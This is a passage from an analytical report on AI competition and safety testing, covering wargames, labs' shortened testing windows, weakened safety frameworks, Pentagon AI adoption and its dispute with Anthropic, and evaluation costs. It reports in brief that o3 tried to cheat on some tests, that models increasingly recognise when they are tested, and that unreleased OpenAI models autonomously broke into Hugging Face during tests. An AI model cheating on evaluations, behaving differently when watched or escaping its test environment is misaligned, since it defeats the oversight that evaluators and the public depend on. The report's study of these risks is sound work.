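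The game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions held over four years and reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. The interests of companies and governments were also hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of the game.

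These observations are useful for finding problems that a simple model leaves out. For example, no formal model described so far includes a company that disagrees with its own government. But nobody ran matching sessions with and without a rival, or with and without a way to verify agreements, so the facilitators cannot say what caused an agreement to fail. They also decided many of the consequences. The Paris session shows how players behave when they believe a chip embargo makes war more likely, but the moderator supplied that link. If a game's designers believe that races are dangerous and cooperation is necessary, its results may well confirm that belief.

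RAND, a policy research organisation, has run exercises focused on the American government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the president after intelligence reports indicated that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for direct government support.

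Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some options would have given companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants' other advice varied with their beliefs. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who expected a large advantage from reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

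Girven, writing about the exercises for RAND, adds that even experienced policymakers struggled to handle technical and geopolitical uncertainty at once. Participants had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true before they could decide what to do, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The formal models differ on a similar question, because they make different assumptions about the value of second place.

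However, the scenario gave participants intelligence that China was racing, which is one of the main points in dispute outside the exercise. It was therefore a better test of how officials might respond to a Chinese race than of whether mistrust alone would start one. Participants' beliefs about the danger could also have been influenced by the advice they favored, as well as the reverse, since a person who already wants to beat China has a reason to play down the danger.

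The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise has produced a sharper contrast, though from only two sessions. In one, the humans won easily after a competent American government, unusually worried about catastrophe, led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In the other, the AI systems won easily, even though China was competent and worried, while the other players acted roughly as people expect them to. A participant in both sessions attributed the difference partly to China having much less leverage than the United States. Chance also played a part, because the player representing the AI drew its goals at random from a range that included friendly and hostile ones.

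### How people compare with the formal models

In the human experiment, people were more likely to play safe after their rival did, which gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's picture of firms that match each other's restraint. But responding to a rival's last move differs from sustaining restraint for years under a threat of permanent retaliation, which no participant played long enough to try.

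Participants responded to danger much less sharply than the formal models predict. With its standard settings, the evolutionary model behind the game predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 and 2 percent at 90. Participants played unsafely 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To match these figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to add so much randomness to the model that a strategy's earnings hardly affected whether it spread. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a few percentage points of yearly hazard separate firms that always race from firms that can pace. If real decision-makers are as insensitive to the level of danger as these participants, their behaviour will change only gradually around such thresholds, and better estimates of the danger may affect it less than the theory predicts.

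Stafford and colleagues expect a state that is behind but still able to win to take the largest risks. The data on falling behind slightly support this, but they are too fragile to be strong evidence. There is hardly any evidence from people on two other important assumptions, which concern hidden capabilities and enmity. The experiment tested neither, because participants could see exactly how far their rival had got and had no reason to hate that rival.

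The tabletop exercises best fit models in which beliefs about the prize decide the outcome. The advisers in Two Moonshots disagreed about the gain from going first and the danger of racing. Players weigh the same two factors in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

None of these experiments compared the same race with and without a mitigation. The closest evidence is about penalties, since a private setback resembles a fine that only a reckless winner might have to pay. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not make people more careful. This is only weak evidence against relying on heavier penalties, because the change only slightly raised the penalty for each extra unsafe move.

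Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, monitoring, liability, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown as subjects for future experiments. A common rule would be easy to test in their game. Before each race, randomly chosen pairs could vote on whether to ban unsafe moves for both players. By the payoffs above, such a ban is worth 59 points to each player. Constant racing is worth 61 at the lowest level of risk but 27 or 7 at the two higher levels, so players who expect a reckless race should vote for the ban only at the higher levels. Other pairs could play under the same ban, but with their moves hidden from each other and inspected only occasionally. A further version could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings, so that people with money at stake would finally face the hazard externality.

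## Whether competition has shortened testing at AI companies

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI companies face real rivals and losses, but nobody controls the conditions under which they race. The best-known evidence that they now test less is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3, a successor to o1, had only days. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. Sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

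OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, instead of the final model. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final model.

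### What the testing times measure

The six-month figure for GPT-4 covers its testing as a whole, while the figure of a few days for o3 is the time that some individual testers had. Other testers had longer, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* quotes METR's statement that it received an earlier checkpoint of o3 three weeks before release. This is better evidence than anonymous recollection because METR was describing its own access. Three weeks is about a ninth of six months, but to know how much an outside evaluator's time shrank, we would have to compare METR's time with o3 to its time with GPT-4.

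In its three weeks of testing, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in 1 to 2 percent of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR warned that more thorough work would probably reveal more problems. OpenAI's own review, described in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, concluded that o3 fell below the level of danger at which the company requires extra safeguards. It is unclear whether a longer test would have changed that judgment.

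In July 2026, some evaluators made the same complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios names neither the evaluators nor the models, so the article is a second report of the same trend but doesn't measure it.

Testers may also need more time than they once did. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but it says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

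Companies could settle much of this by publishing the dates when they began testing each model, gave outsiders access to it and released it to the public. Some have been slow to publish even a safety document. Swan notes that Google issued one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that xAI had not yet issued one for Grok 3.

### Explanations other than competition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models, offers an explanation for shorter tests other than competition. OpenAI can now improve a model with less training than before, so it releases new versions more often. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, but slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, follow only when an internal safety group wants more evidence. OpenAI can also reuse safeguards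 from earlier releases.

Shorter testing of each model could be reasonable. A company that releases six slightly different models a year and tests each for a month does as much testing as one that releases a single model and tests it for six months. If the first company's tests also run faster, it may learn more.

But automation speeds up only some kinds of testing. Anthropic says its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low. They can't show that it is high either, so better evidence has to come mainly from slow studies. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, weaker models. In these tests, testers train a special version of a model to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such training and that it follows best practice. Efficiency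 alone also makes it hard to explain the testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough.

Evaluators' weak bargaining position could also explain part of why testing windows are short. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, and Chan told Axios that evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side". He sees the short windows as a result. Even a company without rivals might give outsiders little time if nothing required it to give them more.

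Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes an o3 tester who blamed demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Even a monopolist would like to sell a popular product sooner, but competition adds the fear that customers who have to wait will go elsewhere and stay there. Competition may also be why companies release models so often, and frequent releases would then be one way it shortens tests. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare releases that faced a close rival with similar ones that did not.

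### What racing did to protein research

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) made such a comparison in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get more credit if they publish first. The field is unusually easy to study because a public database records when researchers collected their data, when they submitted the finished structure and how good it is. The quality scores are based on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can show.

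Hill and Stein estimated how important each of 20,434 new protein structures would have looked beforehand, using facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race over a structure at the 90th percentile of estimated importance than over one at the 10th. Scientists also finished the more important structures sooner and did lower-quality work on them.

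Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for their size and complexity changed Hill and Stein's results very little. A better check was to look at structural-genomics groups, which produced about a fifth of the structures. These publicly funded teams aim to map many proteins and publish papers on only about 20 percent of them, so they have much less to gain from being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should have fallen just as much for important proteins. It fell less, and they spent longer on those proteins.

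Finally, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a randomly chosen group that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same project, and told the others that this was unlikely. The table gives the results of all three comparisons.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
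| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | over 4 months shorter (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey, rival likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the 34th percentile. The second row is the best estimate of competition's own effect, although it assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. The survey does not rely on that assumption, but it records what people say they would do, and only about one in ten of those invited completed it. A larger version of the survey, with 8,237 researchers in several fields, gave similar results, so the pattern is not limited to proteins.

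Hill and Stein say rushing will lower quality when losing the race carries a real penalty and quality comes from steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs. Both conditions seem to hold for AI testing, because a late model can lose customers and more hours of testing usually uncover more problems.

Even a small penalty for losing a race can make people hurry. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they also received less attention. Scientists hurried even though second place was still worth a good deal. In the earlier game with two developers, hurrying was a mistake when second place was worth 90 points out of 100, because a developer that hurried could lose everything in a disaster. A scientist who publishes a poor structure loses much less, because most of the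 burden falls on whoever has to redo the experiment. An AI company that expects others to bear most of the harm from a badly tested model is in a similar position.

The size of the effect in structural biology does not carry over to AI companies. Competition shortened the scientists' work by about 20 percent, while a cut from six months to under a week would be a reduction of about 96 percent. Either competition among AI companies is far more intense, or much of the reported fall comes from automation, smaller releases and the mismatch between the six-month and under-a-week figures. Mistakes are also easier to repair in structural biology. Later researchers recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can often correct a faulty model too, but it could not undo a catastrophe the model had caused.

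### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies are more direct evidence about motives, because some of them mention rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

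Swan reads the clause as permission to release a model with a "critical risk" rating once a rival has released a similar one. That reading leaves out the clause's conditions, but they are weaker than they look. Once one developer has released a dangerous system, a second adds less danger, so its developer can more easily argue that releasing it would barely change the overall risk. A third company could then argue the same. A company that stays slightly safer than the most careless developer may also still be very unsafe.

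*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) found language similar to OpenAI's at three of its rivals. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets it justify a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. According to the paper, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed standards would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

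A promise that depends on what rivals do can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each would speed up if the other did. But OpenAI may use its clause only when doing so would hardly change the overall risk, so the clause gives a careless rival little reason to be more careful.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

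Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now lists separately what it will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the stricter industry list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following it too. It will also publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some circumstances.

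Anthropic gave other reasons as well. It had expected its danger thresholds to be clear, but found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The American government had begun to prioritise competitiveness over safety rules. And some of the planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for a single company to achieve.

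In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

Anthropic's easing of its safety restrictions is the clearest case of a leading company naming competition as a reason to weaken a safety promise. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The explanation also suits Anthropic, since it makes a commercially convenient change look unavoidable. By the company's own account, no developer had yet paused and fallen behind, so Anthropic was responding to a prediction. The old promise also had an exception.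 Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from the previous version saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk.

This suggests that a promise to delay is hard to keep when only one competitor has made it, as the models with repeated choices would predict. It does not show that Anthropic tested any particular model for less time.

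### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention it, to 100 percent.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. Anthropic's score reflects its policy before the February change.

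Some of the lowest scores are for independent testing. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider", which leave companies free to decide whether to pause.

The companies in the closest race do not have the weakest frameworks, as they would if competition alone determined how much companies promise. The five companies that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) average about 25 percent, and the other seven average 15. The leaders may attract more scrutiny, or have more staff to write such documents. Changes over time are more worrying. In 2025 both xAI and Google DeepMind replaced some firm commitments with vaguer ones without clear justification. xAI, for example, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

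The study measures what companies promise, not how long or how well they test. A company could test more or less carefully than its written policy suggests. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised in its framework. The scores also depend on the scorers' judgment, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

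### Harm before release

Longer tests before release would not prevent every harm, because models can cause harm during the tests. During safety tests in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to Axios, the models acted autonomously.

Testing a capable model is itself risky, and longer tests prolong that risk. This is a reason to isolate models better during tests rather than to test them less, since an untested model could cause the same harm after release.

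Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to test models while they are still in training. Chan agrees that earlier tests, tighter isolation and better monitoring would help, but doubts that people can securely contain something much smarter than they are.

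OpenAI's framework covers some of this period. It requires safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, and before large-scale internal use for models one level below that in cybersecurity. For most other dangers, the safeguards against misuse apply only when OpenAI is about to release a model to customers.

Axios does not say that haste caused the breach, so the incident is not evidence that competition has shortened testing. But it does make the tests done before internal use the most important ones. Competition to automate research could shorten these tests, and neither complaints from outside testers nor public release dates would reveal it.

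## Military adoption and military testing

Armed forces buy AI from the companies racing to deploy it, so a model that its developer tested in a hurry can end up in military use. But armed forces also have their own testing offices and formal rules on what tests a weapon must pass before troops rely on it. American documents show both these rules and growing pressure to move faster than the rules allow. China publishes far less about either.

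### What the two countries are buying

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included a separate section for autonomy, totaling $13.4 billion. That sum includes drones and other vehicles, so it is not comparable with the $5 billion for AI research that Scharre cited for 2020. No single figure covers American military AI, because the Pentagon funds office chatbots and missile software from different accounts.

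American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a version built for national security work since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has been called since September 2025, plans to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Other projects would use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target, and would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

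China announces a total defence budget but no figure for AI. The official total rose by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above what Wallace considered normal but below his threshold for an arms race. It was already growing at about that rate before the current AI boom, so the recent increases don't suggest a sudden response to American AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and a parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and ground robots. The parade is good evidence that the hardware exists, but not that it works or that any unit depends on it.

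Some American spending is openly a response to China. When Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, she said that thousands of cheap autonomous systems would help overcome China's advantage in numbers. Hegseth's memorandum calls military AI a race throughout but never mentions China or any rival's programme, though its classified annex may be more specific. It says commercial innovation in the United States is driving the race. Much of this spending would probably happen without a rival, because any large organisation wants better office software and every army has seen in Ukraine what drones can do.

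Military spending on AI that rises in two rival countries at once is weak evidence of an arms race, since both may be buying more because the technology has improved. An increase would be stronger evidence if it followed a particular deployment by the other country, was designed to counter it and went beyond earlier plans. It would also help to know whether countries without a powerful rival were increasing their spending just as fast.

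### How a weapon gets tested

Engineers use developmental tests to check whether a system meets its technical specifications, and they fix it if it does not. In operational tests, troops use the system under realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says these tests are meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat. For example, a drone might recognise tanks perfectly on a test range but fail when someone covers them with branches.

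The army, navy and air force run most of these tests on the weapons they are buying. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and independently assesses the results.

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets additional rules for autonomous weapons. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must go through developmental and operational tests, but senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice.

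| | Before formal development | Before use in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
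| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Faults | The design keeps failures unlikely and limited | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and somebody monitors it for changes |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The main exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, if a human operator can intervene and the targets are objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects the common misunderstanding that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop".

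The review's restraining effect is doubtful. Human Rights Watch (2023), which regards the waiver as a loophole, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the current version clarifies the procedure without imposing major new limits. In a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), Scharre noted that one standard had become softer, because testing and training that once had to "ensure" a weapon would work as intended now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

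The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon. A language model that recommends targets to an officer probably falls outside it, even if the officer nearly always agrees.

### Why AI is harder to test

Nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it might be used. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as the weather, the terrain and the enemy's camouflage, and each can take five values. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At 1,000 simulated trials a day, running each combination once would take almost 27 years. Engineers can often predict how a conventional weapon will behave between two tested conditions, but this is harder for a system that has learned from data, because a small change in its input can produce a large change in its behavior.

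Testers therefore must rely on a sample. If a system fails in one engagement in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. So testers need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the sample, and a competent enemy will look for conditions that were not tested.

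A test result applies only to the version tested. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, and each time, the Pentagon and the companies that host the model test the replacement before approving it. If the Pentagon wanted to run 3,000 new trials in a month, it would have to run 100 a day.

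Testers can save time where they have good reason to think a new version behaves like the last. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, testers check after a change that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where possible, and do additional tests on any new "operating state" of the weapon. This works well for software whose states engineers can list, but it is much less clear what a new operating state would mean for a large neural network, which has no such list.

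### "Speed wins"

In his memorandum, Hegseth orders officials to make new AI models available to troops within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Arbel and Tokson give "alignment" its usual meaning in AI, but the memorandum does not define the word. Because the passage is about adoption rates and cycle times, it could also mean agreement among the department's many offices. Either way, the memorandum tells officials to accept imperfection in return for speed.

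There is a reasonable case for deploying models quickly. Delay can also harm soldiers, if they go into battle without a tool that would have protected them. Newer models are often more reliable as well as more capable, so a year of testing may leave troops with a worse model in the meantime. Hegseth also wants testing to continue in the field, with operators reporting problems within days, and their reports may reveal things that a test range could not.

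But the memorandum applies the same judgment to everything from office chatbots to weapons, although a weapon's mistake, which may kill the wrong people, is far more serious than a chatbot's, which may waste an afternoon. It doesn't estimate either risk. It also rewards speed. Officials must report every month on how quickly the main projects deploy AI. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to their missions, with no comparable measure of how often it fails.

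The memorandum requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, because Congress has required it by law. Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, so the board may well be able to waive parts of it.

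### Cuts to the testing office

Seven months earlier, Hegseth had ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The changes would save more than $300 million a year. Cutting a few dozen jobs could account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving presumably comes from the contractors, who had supplied much of the office's specialist knowledge.

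Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous". Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials were less alarmed. They thought the office's second opinions might get worse, but that safety might not suffer because the armed services would still do their own tests.

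A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. Staff said they had more programmes than they could handle, including some in unfamiliar fields. They feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. The end of one contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

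GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes it oversees shrank from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Before the cuts, there were about three programmes per civilian post. On the shorter list, there were almost six per post in June and almost four in January. The cyber team regained nearly all its posts, but the land weapons team had 5, down from 19.

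The audit is good evidence that a government in a hurry reduced independent testing, but not that competition with China was the reason. Hegseth's order mentions cost and speed, and no rival. The audit covers all major weapons, of which AI systems are only a part, and does not identify any weapon that failed because of the cuts.

### The thin record on Chinese testing

The Chinese armed forces also have formal testing rules. Regulations that took effect in February 2022 lay out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once a weapon is in service, according to the official announcement. In a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, China called on countries to keep AI weapons under human control and improve their ability to assess the technology's safety.

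There is no known Chinese counterpart to the GAO audit, and no public record of how long China tests its AI weapons or how many fail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rules have much effect, and any American official's claim about whether China skips its tests is a guess. Chinese officials know more about American testing, because they can read Hegseth's memorandum and the audit of his testing office. If they conclude that the United States has decided to accept more risk to move faster, they may feel pressure to do the same.

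### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier might try to impose limits that its military customer would not adopt itself. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Hegseth's January memorandum then required "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts.

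On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

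Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon replied that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier controlling how the military lawfully uses its product.

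Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the restrictions existed only in the contract. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

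A model could refuse an order during a battle even if its developer had no remote control over it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because of how Anthropic had set it up. But tests before deployment are a good way to find such refusals, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests would not be enough.

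In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

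Even if Anthropic won its case completely, it could not hold the military to its restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Because one supplier can withhold only its own model, keeping AI out of autonomous weapons would require every capable supplier to refuse or a common rule that binds them all.

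Anthropic had some bargaining power because its product was good. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by April several agencies were seeking or using the company's newest model, Mythos, despite the ban. Such power lasts only as long as a company's technical lead, and using it was expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The courts are deciding how much the government may punish a supplier for refusing its demands, which will affect how many other suppliers are willing to refuse.

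### Do armies have their own reasons to test?

An unreliable weapon endangers the people who use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Armies should therefore have a stronger reason to test than companies whose products mostly harm other people when they fail. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also shows how seriously it takes the risk of a model failing during an operation.

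Armies want reliable weapons, which is a good reason to expect that they will never stop testing, but not that they will test enough. The officials who buy a weapon answer for its cost and schedule, while the troops who depend on it may not use it in combat for years. An independent testing office is therefore useful, and cutting one matters even if every general wants reliable weapons. Self-interest also only motivates an army to prevent harm to itself. A weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers hurts its owner much less than one that attacks its owner's tanks, and a surveillance system can work perfectly and still harm the people it monitors.

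An army that expects a war soon may sensibly prefer a weapon that fails 5 percent of the time to one that fails 1 percent of the time but arrives two years later. If its rival reasons the same way, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with less reliable weapons. They also share some of the danger, because a weapon that fires by mistake in a crisis could start a war that neither wanted.

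## What testing costs and who can pay for it

To test carefully, a developer has to pay for computing power, test tasks and experts, and the testing may also delay a release. A government that wants more testing needs to know whether the expense or the delay matters more, because a grant can pay for experts but cannot recover lost time.

### The parts of the bill

The most visible cost is running the model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), which draws on work by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, describes a public project called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The project tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The models ran as agents, which use tools and work through many steps. The project spent about $40,000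 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run. But costs vary enormously, and testing one frontier model on all of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. Spending more does not reliably produce better scores. One agent completed 40 percent of a set of web tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42 percent for $171.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers need to repeat their tests. On a customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running all the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

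Grading a test can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, which takes about $8,000 of model usage. Grading the results costs $1,320 with a small model, but would cost about $16,600 with OpenAI's stronger o1. OpenAI also built a cheaper version that skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full test.

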